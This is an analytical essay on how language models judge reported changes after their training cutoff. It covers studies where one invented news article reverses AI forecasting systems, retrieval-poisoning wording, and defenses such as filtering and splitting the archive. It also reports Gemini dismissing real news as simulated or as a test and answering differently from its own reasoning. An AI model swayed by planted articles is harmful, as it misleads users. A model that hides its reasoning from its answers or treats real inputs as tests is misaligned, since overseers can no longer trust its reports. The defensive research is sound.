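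The wording of a claim can affect how persuasive it is, even when its content stays the same. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and analyzed the responses of 16 models, including only facts that each model knew. Commands to remember a claim, formal language and appeals to authority were more persuasive than average. Hedged claims and reports of what someone else believes were less persuasive.

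None of the 19 wordings presented the claim as a recent change, so the study does not measure the effect of recency. But it does point to a problem with CorruptRAG. Its mention of the latest data is also an appeal to authority, so the text could be persuasive because it claims to have evidence, whatever its date.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 open-weight models preferred information attributed to governments and newspapers over information attributed to individuals and social media. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. A fair test of claims of recency must therefore keep the source and the number of repetitions the same.

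### An experiment that would isolate the claim of change

The experiment would give a model the same false answer from the same source in three forms. A bare assertion would state that Soto plays for the White Sox. A correction would add that the answer "Padres" had always been wrong, and a change claim would add that it had been right until he changed teams. The texts would have the same length and publication date and contain no other appeal to evidence.

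The most useful comparison is between the change claim and the correction. Both include the old answer and a reason to reject it, so any difference in their effects should come from the reason. The bare assertion omits the old answer, so comparing it with the change claim would again mix the effect of recency with that of disputing another answer.

The experiment should include both mutable and stable facts, using only questions for which the model gives the old answer without a document. A change claim is more plausible than a correction for a well-known player's team, but less plausible for a birthplace. Let F be the rate of false adoption for a given wording and kind of fact. The difference

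D = [F(change, mutable) − F(correction, mutable)] − [F(change, stable) − F(correction, stable)]

would be positive if the model took into account whether the fact can change. If the change claim raised false adoption equally for both kinds of fact, D would be zero. The language of recency would then be persuasive even where it makes no sense, as it seems to be in the World Cup example.

Experiments should also test each text both alone and beside correct documents. If the change claim is more persuasive only when correct documents are present, it works mainly by discrediting them. If it is more persuasive even alone, it also affects how much the model relies on its own memory.

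The test would need about 900 questions per wording to detect a rise from 80% to 85% in how often a model adopts false claims, or fewer if all the wordings shared the same questions. It should also include genuine updates, because wording that makes false claims more persuasive may also help a model accept true ones.

Even if calling the old answer outdated has a separate effect, a model may be right to give that wording some weight. Suppose 20% of true transfer reports include a statement that older information is out of date, compared with 10% of honest mistakes. In the earlier example of ordinary sports reporting, the statement would double the odds that a report is true, from 21:1 to 42:1. But someone planting false reports can include it every time. If they did, the odds in the earlier example of planted reports would fall from 5:7 to 1:7, reducing the chance that the report is true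 from 42% to about 13%.

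## Can a model tell a real update from an invented one?

The wording of a report can make a model more likely to accept it, but it can't establish that the event happened. Models can partly distinguish invented news from genuine news. But when they judge articles one at a time, they label almost half of the genuine ones as invented, and when they use an invented article to answer a question, they seldom treat it as doubtful.

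The most direct evidence comes from forecasting systems, which use language models to predict events from recent news. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested whether a single invented article could change such predictions.

### One invented article

Zhang and Stadie used 183 questions about stocks, such as how far a share price would move in five days, and 308 yes-or-no questions about sports, politics and the economy. Most of the yes-or-no questions came from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The news ran from February to August 2026, after the cutoffs of the five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Without news in their context, all five answered "unknown" to about 20 questions on events in 2026.

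For each forecasting question, a language model that was not being tested wrote a news story about an invented event that favored one outcome, without stating a forecast. Zhang and Stadie searched the web to check that nobody had reported such an event, and a person reviewed every article. In one story, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Disney $2.5 billion. After finding this story, one system changed its forecast for Disney shares from a rise of 1.4% to a fall of 2.4%.

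The Disney story is a new-event claim, because a fine does not replace anything the model had learned about the company. The study therefore provides little evidence about how strongly a model holds to an old answer when given a new one. It is still relevant to fabricated updates, because a model can't refute either a new-event claim or an update from memory.

In the main test, each model read the invented article followed by four genuine passages. Zhang and Stadie took the forecasts that disagreed with the article when the model had not read it, and counted how many switched to agree with it. Across the three models used in every experiment, 82% of these stock forecasts reversed. Rates for individual models ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. On the yes-or-no questions, 74% of opposing forecasts reversed, with little difference between models. The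 rate was 88% for politics and 83% for economics, but only 51% for sports.

Some forecasts change from one run to the next. When Zhang and Stadie reran the stock questions without adding an article, 17% of the opposing forecasts reversed. They also put a genuine article that the system had not found itself in the invented article's position. The genuine article changed 22% of stock decisions (up, down or too small a move to act on), compared with 64% for the invented one. On the yes-or-no questions, the figures were 17% and 52%.

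These comparisons show that the content of the invented article mattered, not just the presence of another document, but they don't show that false news is more persuasive than true news. Each invented story described an event chosen to matter for the question, whereas the genuine articles were other news from the same weeks. A true report of a $2.5 billion fine should also lower a forecast for Disney. The reversal is an error only because nobody imposed the fine, and where invented reports are rare, a model is right to follow such an article.

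### Asking whether an article is invented

Zhang and Stadie next tested whether four of the models could identify the invented articles. They took 195 of the five-passage sets, 975 passages in all, and showed the passages to the models one at a time. They gave the current date in the prompt, told the models to expect recent dates and judge the content, and asked whether the passage was fabricated. The models had to answer yes or no and give a short reason.

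The last column of the table is the first rate divided by the second. It shows the factor by which a "yes" raises the odds that a passage is invented.

| Model | Invented passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Effect of a flag on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | ×4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | ×2.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | ×1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | ×1.5 |
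| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | ×2.1 |

The models flagged 98% of the invented passages, but they also flagged 46% of the genuine ones. Even in this test, where one passage in five was invented, about 65% of the flagged passages were genuine.

Ordinary news probably contains a much smaller share of invented articles. Suppose 100 articles out of 10,000 are invented. At the average rates in the table, the models would flag 98 of them, along with about 4,520 of the 9,900 genuine articles. Only about 2% of the flagged articles would be invented. GLM-5.3 Flash would do better, but the share would still be below 5%. At the average rates, most flagged articles would be invented only if at least 32% of all articles were.

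A flag is therefore a poor reason to reject a report. In the earlier example of ordinary sports reporting, the odds that a reported transfer was true were 21 to 1. A flag would lower them to about 10 to 1, so the report would still be 91% likely to be true.

A pass is more informative than a flag. The models passed 54% of the genuine passages but only 2% of the invented ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a report is genuine by about 26. In the earlier example of planted reports, this would raise the chance that a transfer report is true from 42% to 95%. But the calculation assumes that the planted reports resemble Zhang and Stadie's invented articles. If someone can write a false story that passes the check, the same reasoning would make that story more believable.

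### Picking the odd one out

The models did much better when Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five passages was invented. They identified it in 94% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

This shows that the models have some information about which passage is invented. Picking one of five only requires finding the most suspicious passage, but judging a single passage also requires a threshold for suspicion, and most of the models set theirs far too low. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but they would have to be very rare. If 1 article in 100 is invented, a model that catches nearly all the invented ones can flag no more than about 1% of the genuine ones if at least half of its flags are to be correct. The yes-or-no answers don't show whether any threshold could achieve this.

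Telling the model that exactly one passage is invented also gives it a large hint. A model reading real news isn't told how many articles, if any, are invented. If all five passages were genuine, a model given the same instruction would still have to label one as invented.

The signal may reflect an article's style or relevance rather than its truth, because a language model wrote every invented article to bear on one particular question. A program for detecting machine-written text placed about a third of the invented stock articles outside its range for genuine news. The invented article also came first in the original sets, which may have helped it stand out if the models saw the passages in that order.

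Other evidence suggests that a model's suspicion depends partly on the kind of story. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested whether four models could tell real articles from fake ones in an older news collection. DeepSeek-V3.2 called genuine entertainment stories fake 10.1 percentage points more often than genuine reports on subjects such as politics and crime. The gap was 8.8 points for GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no comparable gap. Rewriting the entertainment stories in a more formal style had only small and inconsistent effects. Some models may therefore be too quick to reject true reports about celebrities, whose relationships and jobs often change.

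### Doubts that do not reach the answer

A model that can recognize a suspicious article might still not check for one while doing another task. Zhang and Stadie had Gemini 3.7 Flash read the reasons models gave for their stock forecasts. When the forecasting models had read five passages, they gave the invented event as a reason for 95% of their forecasts, and only 6% of their explanations questioned whether it was real.

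The forecasting prompt warned that the evidence might be unreliable and told the models to weigh it critically, so a general warning was not enough. But the prompt also limited the explanation to two or three sentences, so a model might have left out doubts it had. The reversal rates suggest that any such doubts had little effect.

Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two commercial forecasting systems from their published descriptions and had them search a fixed news archive. One, the AIA Forecaster, has ten copies of a model search and forecast separately. The other, from xAI, averages eight forecasts by the company's Grok model. At least one copy found the invented article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a system that searched once. Searching more widely helps these systems find relevant news, but it also makes them more likely to find invented news.

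The AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of opposing stock forecasts when the invented article was placed in its first search results, compared with 80% for the systems that searched once. Each copy read about 22 passages, so one article had less influence. The copies' explanations were no more skeptical, though, and only 4% expressed doubt about the event. The reversal rate also depended on the model, and was 96% when Grok 4.20 ran the AIA Forecaster.

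The AIA Forecaster also has a supervisor that reads the ten forecasts and can search again. In 29% of runs with an invented article, it noted that the event was reported by only one news agency or was missing from other coverage. But it can replace the average of the ten forecasts only when it is highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. When the system had to find the article on its own, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast toward the invented article.

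This rule makes it hard for doubt to affect the final forecast. A supervisor that doubts the evidence is unlikely to be highly confident in its own forecast, so the system keeps the average. Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to events that only one source reports, but nobody has tested this in their system.

Models also failed to become more cautious when they read two invented articles pointing in opposite directions. One article reported that Texas Instruments had won a large supply contract with Apple, and the other that the US government was suing it. GLM-5.3 Flash forecast a 4.0% rise in the share price when the contract article came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit article came first. Across 41 questions, 83% of the 614 explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged about the direction. The conflict was a reason to be less sure which way the shares would move,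 though it didn't prove that either article was invented, because a company can win a contract and be sued at the same time.

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) describes a similar gap in systems that retrieve documents. Models that detected contradictory evidence often failed to handle it safely. Prompting them to be more careful made them more aware of the problem but often made their answers worse.

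A user who looked only at average accuracy would miss the problem. Models predicted the direction of a stock correctly 48% of the time without the invented article and 52% with it. When the article pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when it happened to point the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. The articles were right about half the time, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

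### The cost of filtering the news

A system can use the yes-or-no question as a filter and drop every passage that the model labels as invented. In Zhang and Stadie's test, this reduced reversals on stock questions from 74% to 23%, not far above the 17% that occurred without an invented article. The filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles, but also 34% of the genuine passages. It removed 47% of the genuine articles that Zhang and Stadie added as a comparison. A system would lose almost half of its genuine updates if the filter removed them at the same rate.

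Another defense splits the news archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and reports the median. One invented article can then affect only one of the eight forecasts. This reduced reversals from 82% to 14% but weakened the response to a genuine new article by about a third.

Zhang and Stadie then combined the two defenses and measured their side effects on days without invented articles. The defended system discarded 39% of the genuine passages it retrieved. Its decisions differed from the undefended system's 29% of the time. Rerunning the undefended system changed 9% of decisions, so the defenses accounted for about 20 points of the difference. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast also required 48 model calls, 40 of them for filtering. Attacks adapted to the defenses still sometimes succeeded.

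The defenses did not measurably reduce accuracy. But short-term stock forecasts are right only about half the time, so the test could easily have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Discarding the only true report would do clearer harm on a question about which team a player has joined, because the model would have no other source for the answer.

### Cues that do not depend on memory

A model that has no memory of an event can still check whether a report is plausible, whether independent sources support it, whether its source has been reliable, and whether it fits other facts from the same period. Each of these checks can help, but none works for every claim.

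General knowledge exposes only some false claims. The 240 false claims described earlier, from *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, came from a larger set of 800 about the same eight events. GPT-4o-mini reported that general knowledge could refute 370 of the 800 and that it had no reliable basis for judging 398, almost half. Of the remaining 32, it reported that 31 resembled known conspiracy theories and that it recalled a relevant fact for one.

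The share of false claims that GPT-4o-mini had no basis for judging depended on the event. It was only 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum, which has long attracted conspiracy theories. For the Paris Olympics, the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore and two other events, it was 55–63%. Many invented details about such events are ordinary, as is an invented transfer.

GPT-4o-mini also rated how believable the 240 false claims and 40 true ones were, from 1 to 7. It rated the true claims 1.27 points higher than the false ones that general knowledge could refute, but only 0.28 points higher than those it had no basis for judging. This division of the false claims depends on the model's own account of what it knew. The experiment did not divide the true claims this way, so it does not show how often the model would rate a true but surprising event as implausible.

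The researchers then gave the model a briefing on persuasion techniques common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear, with a reminder that true claims can use them too. On the claims it had no basis for judging, the gap grew from 0.28 to 1.66 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap also grew, from 0.88 to 1.96 points, but fell to 0.44 when the briefing left out the reminder, because it believed true claims less. A language model had written all the false claims, whereas the true ones came from news and official sources, so the briefing may have worked partly by helping the models recognize a style. It would help little with a plain sentence such as "Soto has joined the White Sox", which contains no fear, conspiracy or emotional language.

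**Independent corroboration.** The lack of a second report can be strong evidence against a claim if a real event would have attracted attention. Suppose 5% of real moves by stars like Juan Soto lack a second independent report after a day, while invented moves always lack one. The lack of a second report would then cut the earlier odds of 21 to 1 that the move is real to about even. If the figure were 60% for little-known players, the odds would fall only to about 13 to 1. These percentages are assumptions, and the reasoning works only if the model can see enough news to notice what is missing, for which five passages are too few.

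Requiring a second source also delays true news. Lai cites Michael Jackson's death in 2009, which the celebrity news site TMZ reported nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. A model that waited for confirmation would have been wrong in the meantime.

Models are also poor at counting independent sources and can respond mainly to repeated text instead. In one experiment, Schuster and colleagues set a claim from a government agency against a different claim from social media. Showing the social media claim twice under two account names shifted the models' preferences toward it by an average of 33.9 points. Showing it twice under the same name shifted them by 30.0 points, although this added no new source. When the claim appeared only once, with both account names above it, the shift was 6.2 points.

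An outlet that seldom invents stories deserves more trust, but that helps a model only if it takes the source into account. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave small forecasting models invented news articles. The articles moved the forecasts by 21 percentage points whether they carried the names of major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets most common in the archive.

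This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that models prefer information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals. But their models chose between two conflicting claims with the sources shown. Lu and Zhang's system summarized the articles before making a forecast, and the summaries may have left out the publishers' names. Even a name in the text is weak evidence, because anyone can type it. To use a source's track record, a system has to confirm where the article came from.

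**Fit with dated facts.** Recent facts about the people and places in a report can help a model judge it. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave models web page titles, with their sources and dates, and had them classify 4,392 claims about news from November 2025 as real, fake or ambiguous. With titles from at least three days before each event, GPT-5.1 gave the right final verdict on 52% of the claims. This rose to 79% with titles up to the day of the event and 81% with titles from the next three days. All the titles were genuine, so the test does not show how models would do if some were invented.

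For 84% of the claims, human reviewers judged that the earliest evidence was not enough to reach a verdict. When "ambiguous" counted as the right answer for those claims, GPT-5.2 scored 81% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 24%. A model that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 84%, so a high score does not prove a model can tell which claims are still open. But Llama's low score shows that some models give a firm verdict when the evidence can't support one.

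The background facts also have to be current. After their tests, Zhang and Stadie found that three of the invented articles named an outdated officeholder. An up-to-date list of officeholders would expose such a mistake. But if the office changed hands after the model's cutoff, the model would remember the old name, which could make the invented article look right and a genuine one look wrong.

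## Why do models sometimes reject changes that really happened?

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's model Gemini 3 just before its release and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025. Its responses repeatedly gave the year as 2024, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About the Year* (2025). When Karpathy gave it articles and images from 2025, it labeled them all fake. It listed supposed signs that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made and cited tiny details in image search results as evidence of forgery. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model ran a search and accepted that he had been right. His account appears in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025).

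### Real news treated as fiction

Karpathy suspected that his early version of the model had a "stale system prompt", meaning out-of-date standing instructions. That can't explain the similar behavior Alice Blair describes in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), because the system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. In its written reasoning, the model called the date an "implied future date" and treated the newsletter as a "purely fictional scenario" and GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as imaginary. It then returned ordinary editing suggestions that showed no sign of this reasoning.

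Models sometimes doubt a change even when search results report it. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) collects examples from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 Pro had current news in its context. Asked who leads the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it described the news reports as suggesting "alternate reality or satire". In its reasoning on another question, it called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and decided to answer as if they were real. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user reports that the earlier model attributed dates from 2025 to a faulty system clock.

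These are individual users' reports, so they don't show how often models reject real changes. They all concern Gemini, though other chatbots have also given wrong answers about real events in Venezuela. The reports do show that a model can reason that a change didn't happen and still answer as if it did. An experiment that scored only final answers would count the reply about Hegseth as an accepted update and Karpathy's exchange as a rejection, although the reasoning was similar in both cases.

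### Taking the cutoff for the present

Nobody has established why Gemini behaved this way. One explanation that fits the reports is that the model treated the end of its training data as the present. The chance c that a fact has changed since the cutoff depends on how much time has passed, so a model that operates as if no time has passed will treat every report of a later change as false.

The earlier formulas show how strong this effect is. If a fact changes at a yearly rate r and y years have passed, then c/(1−c) = e^(r·y) − 1, and so

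odds that the claim is true = (t/f) × (e^(r·y) − 1)

The table applies this to a report that a player has changed teams. The assumptions are the same as before: a player moves once every four years on average, and a report is 50 times as likely to appear if the move is real as if it isn't.

| Time the model assumes has passed since its cutoff | Chance that the player has moved | Chance that the report is true |
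|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One day | 0.07% | 3% |
| One week | 0.5% | 19% |
| One month | 2.1% | 51% |
| One year | 22% | 93% |
| Two years | 39% | 97% |

When only the assumed date changes, the same report from the same source can go from almost certainly false to almost certainly true. An article dated later than the assumed date seems even less credible, because no honest source could have written it yet. The remaining explanations are fiction, forgery and tests, and these are the ones that appear in Gemini's reasoning.

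A model doesn't need to know today's date to avoid the mistake of assuming that no time has passed since its training cutoff. Developers release models months after the cutoff and keep them in service for a year or more. For Claude Fable 5, the time between cutoff and use will range from about four months to at least 16. If a question is equally likely to come at any time in that period, the chance that a player has moved averages about 19%, and an ordinary report of a move is about 92% likely to be true.

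The explanation also suggests why Karpathy's articles failed and the search tool succeeded. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance that the year is 2025, a 5% chance that it is 2024 and the user is playing a trick, and a 94% chance that it is 2024 and the user is sincere. A convincing article from 2025 rules out the last possibility. The remaining odds are 1 to 5, so the chance that it is 2025 rises to 17%. If a trickster could forge any number of articles, a hundred more would leave it at 17%.

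Search results are normally stronger evidence than the user's articles because the user doesn't control them. If a trickster could fake them only one time in 100, they would raise the odds to 20 to 1, or about 95%. But if the model suspects that the whole situation is simulated, including the search tool, the results are no better evidence than the articles. Gemini's reasoning in February 2026 fits that pattern. The underlying error is the 1% that the model starts with, though all these figures are invented for illustration.

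Blair's alternative explanation is that Google trained Gemini 3 so heavily on tests that it treats almost anything as one. When asked during a casual coding task, the model put the chance that it was being evaluated at between 10% and 65%. This error affects t/f in the formula rather than y. If a model treats its documents as probably made up, it assigns a report about the same probability whether or not the change happened, so t/f falls toward 1 and the report carries little weight.

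Giving a model the correct date should fix the first error but not the second. Blair's system prompt included the correct date and the doubts persisted, which favors Blair's explanation. This evidence isn't decisive, because a model's strong prior that the year is 2024 may outweigh the date in the prompt. Both errors may also occur together.

When Wallat and colleagues stated the current date and the model's cutoff in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B accepted more genuine updates but also more fabricated ones. A longer gap between the two dates makes any claim that a mutable fact has changed more plausible, whether it is true or false.

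### How well models locate their own cutoff

A model needs both today's date and its own cutoff to work out how much time has passed since its knowledge ends. A system can supply today's date automatically, but models often give the wrong cutoff, and the cutoff the developer states may not match when the model's knowledge ends.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured models' cutoffs by testing them on news events. They wrote 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered before the event. Each model answered without documents and was told to say when it did not know. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical method then searched the scores, in order of event date, for sharp drops in the average. The table compares the dates of these drops with the cutoffs stated by the developers and by the models when asked.

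| Model | Developer's date | Model's own reply | Measured boundaries | Refusals after the last boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
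| Gemma-3-27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

About 20 of the 34 models with a measured boundary gave a cutoff earlier than their last measured boundary, and ten were early by at least a year. The effect on c depends on whether the model has today's date. If it does, giving too early a cutoff makes the gap between the cutoff and today look longer, and changes look more likely. If it doesn't, and it infers the date from its supposed cutoff, it will place the present too early and be more likely to treat real news as impossible. Pęzik and colleagues did not test either effect.

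Several models had two or more boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024 and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the steps may correspond to different phases of training. But 11 models from nine developers share an early boundary in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine companies changed their training data at the same point. The questions may get harder after that date, or the web may contain less text about later events. Either way, a model may have only patchy knowledge of changes that happened well before its official cutoff.

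Refusal rates for questions about events after the last boundary ranged from 13% for Gemma-3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. A model that answers anyway gives an outdated or invented answer, and a true report will then seem wrong because it conflicts with that answer. A model that declines has no such conflict. But declining doesn't mean that a model allows for the passage of time. Despite Gemini 2.5 Flash's high refusal rate, a model of the same generation took a 2025 date for a clock error.

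A developer can train a model to decline questions about events after a stated date, even if it learned about some of them. Measurements that treat a sharp rise in refusals as the end of the model's knowledge may therefore place that end too early.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, separately tested what models know and what they claim to know, using the same facts. They used 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. For each fact, a model first picked a value from three or four options. A separate question listed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. The scoring removed most of the benefit of repeating last month's figure or always answering that rates had not changed. Guessing would score about 27%.

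Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to about chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but its responses still claimed knowledge of facts from as late as the first quarter of 2023. Its answers about those seven quarters were therefore guesses, which a true document could easily contradict, though Qian and colleagues did not test how models respond to documents.

GPT-5 had the opposite fault, claiming to know too little about the period its knowledge covered. Both its accuracy and its claims to know dropped off in the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff. Over the whole set, it claimed to know 38% of the facts but answered 76% of the scored ones correctly. It was right on 61% of those it said it did not know. It claimed to know only 5% of the share prices, its lowest rate for any type of fact, but picked the right price 59% of the time.

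Where a model's knowledge appears to end depends on how it is measured. When Qian and colleagues changed their threshold for deciding this, the gap between GPT-4o's measured and claimed cutoffs grew from one quarter to six, while Llama's stayed at six or seven. The kind of fact matters even more. LLMLagBench put Llama-3.3-70B's last boundary at September 2023, more than two years later than Qian and colleagues did. News events get far more coverage than a month's exact inflation figure, so one model can have different effective cutoffs for different subjects, and no single date would work for judging every claim.

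Qian and colleagues also told the models to assume that today was a date just before each fact became known, and to predict the value. This changed how GPT-5 described its answers but had little effect on their accuracy. Its claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Similarly, when Gemini replied about current news, its reasoning treated the present as hypothetical, but its answers were mostly right.

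### Old and new answers in the same memory

A model can also give an outdated answer when the change happened before its cutoff. Its training data then includes the new fact, but may include many more texts with the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* calls this parametric temporal conflict. When the question has no date, the model gives the old answer a higher probability. Naming a date after the change can make the new answer more probable, and the paper found that a date in the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of such cases.

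The researchers looked for these conflicts in 8,746 handovers of posts such as head of state, chief executive and head coach. They compared the probabilities that four small models gave to the old and new holders' names. When the question included no date, the old holder's name was more probable in 53–54% of cases. To separate conflicts from gaps in the models' knowledge, the researchers kept only the handovers where the new name was reasonably probable when the question included a date. Of those, 4.1–10.3% met the definition of a conflict, depending on the model.

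The recovery rate therefore describes a small group of cases, selected because the model had already favored the newer name when the question included a date. The person who supplied the date also knew when the new officeholder had taken the post. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two names, no method consistently produced the new one. The experiment shows that a model can contain both answers, but it doesn't provide a general way to make models give the newer one.

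The models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. When the researchers copied a model's activity at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one, the model's preferred name switched in 72–85% of conflicts. The later layers could evidently produce either name, and the date helped determine which one the model preferred.

Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs on Evolving Knowledge with evolveQA*, found signs of the same problem in larger models. They built questions from announcements by the cloud services AWS and Azure and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. For each of 12 models, the right answer was the latest one published before that model's stated cutoff. A separate set of questions from the same sources covered facts that had not changed.

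On open-ended questions about AWS and the outbreak reports, the models scored 6 to 31 points lower on changing facts than on static ones. For Azure, the drop reached 27 points, though one small model scored slightly higher on the changing facts. Many of the errors were outdated answers. On AWS questions, GPT-5-mini gave the current answer 29.6% of the time, an outdated one 42.9% and an otherwise wrong one 27.4%.

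When a model gave an outdated answer, it chose the current one 32–45% of the time, depending on the subject, if the same question was multiple choice. Some of these choices must have been lucky guesses, but Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that models have often learned the newer fact and fail to recall it. The gap between changing and static facts is a less certain measure of conflict, because the two sets contain different questions and the changing facts may simply be more obscure.

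Stating only the current date generally did not help on evolveQA, which seems to contradict the 61–81% recovery. The results probably differ because the study that found the recovery selected cases that respond to a date and compared two given names, whereas evolveQA included all changed facts and required a written answer. Adding the topic and the specific detail at issue helped more, by up to 11 points. A date may do little unless the prompt also helps the model retrieve the relevant fact.

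These conflicts could make a model reject a true document for contradicting its default answer, even though the model's weights also contain support for the new answer. This is an inference, because neither study gave models a document to accept or reject.

### One document or several that disagree

Models seem more likely to reject new information when the documents in their context disagree. Özer and Yıldız summarize two 2024 studies, by Xie and colleagues and by Kortukov and colleagues, which found that models can follow an outside source when it is coherent and unambiguous. When the context holds both supporting and conflicting evidence, models, especially larger ones, tend to rely on what they learned in training.

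In their own experiments, Özer and Yıldız show how mixed material causes errors, though they do not test this fallback directly. They gave three models a Wikipedia page and a question about a particular year, such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. A recent version of the page usually names several teams. On questions that the models had answered correctly without a page, adding the latest version cut accuracy to 76–78%. On questions they had got wrong, it raised accuracy to only 60–62%. These errors don't prove that the models fell back on memory, because a model could also have picked another team from the page.

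This difference between one document and several helps reconcile Gemini's refusals with the high acceptance rates in other experiments. Wallat and colleagues' models accepted most genuine updates, but their context contained a single fluent passage and nothing to contradict it. When a model receives one new article among several old ones, the old articles can contradict the new one.

The effect of a user's unsupported claim is harder to judge. Jeripity Venkata's one-sentence challenges often changed models' answers, but those challenges cited a new source. Karpathy began his exchange with an unsupported assertion, though he soon added articles. He was also asking the model to change its belief about the current date, which affects its view of every recent event, whereas a passage about a player's team contradicts only one fact. No experiment has compared all these situations using the same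 models and the same change, so this account of why the results differ is an inference.

Documents also normally disagree after a real change. On the day a player joins a new team, nearly every web page still lists him with the old one. A model that follows the majority will reject the news until enough pages report the move. The same tendency protects models against lies. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding correct texts made plain false statements far less effective. Outdated texts would probably weaken a true report in the same way, though the experiment did not test that.

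The model should consider when each document was written. An article from before the supposed move would name the old team whether or not he later left, so, like the model's memory, it is no evidence against the report. A later article that still names the old team is evidence against it. If only 5% of articles written after a real move still named the old team, one such article would cut the earlier odds of 21 to 1 to about even.

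Özer and Yıldız's remedy is a system that first extracts the facts from each document into a list arranged by subject, relation and time, then answers from the matching entries alone. It kept 90–92% of the answers that the models had already got right and corrected 81–83% of those they had got wrong. But the method relies on the dates given in the documents, and an invented update can include a date just as a real one can.

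## Does searching the web settle the question?

A web search can correct a model that rejects a real change, as it did when Karpathy turned on Gemini 3's search tool. But chatbots don't always search when they need to, and a search can also return an invented claim. Even a good search may not show whether a very recent report is true, because other outlets may not have covered the event yet.

### When a chatbot doesn't search

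On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and social media had caused confusion. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and that contrary claims were probably misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. Perplexity's denial was flawed because Maduro being president in late 2025 is no evidence against a raid in January 2026.

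Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models whose training data had ended, which was in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). When they asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. They argue that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so old training data can't explain why one answer was wrong and the other right. They blame inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching takes time and computing power, so an automated step decides which questions need it, and the companies don't disclose how that step works.

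Other explanations also fit the evidence. Marcus got a correct answer from ChatGPT only a couple of hours after Wired's test and suspected that OpenAI had patched this particular problem. The web also had more coverage by 5 January, when most of the four chatbots that Republic World (2026) tested gave accurate answers. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask the same question many times within an hour and record when the chatbot searched.

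A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on it, which could have led to its outdated answer. If so, such a system is less likely to look up a real change properly when the change is surprising.

In *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, the European Broadcasting Union used a watermark detector to show that some widely shared pictures of the capture came from Google's AI tools. At the time, the White House had confirmed the operation but had not yet released an official image of Maduro in custody. A chatbot could therefore have been right to distrust the photos but wrong to conclude that the capture had not happened.

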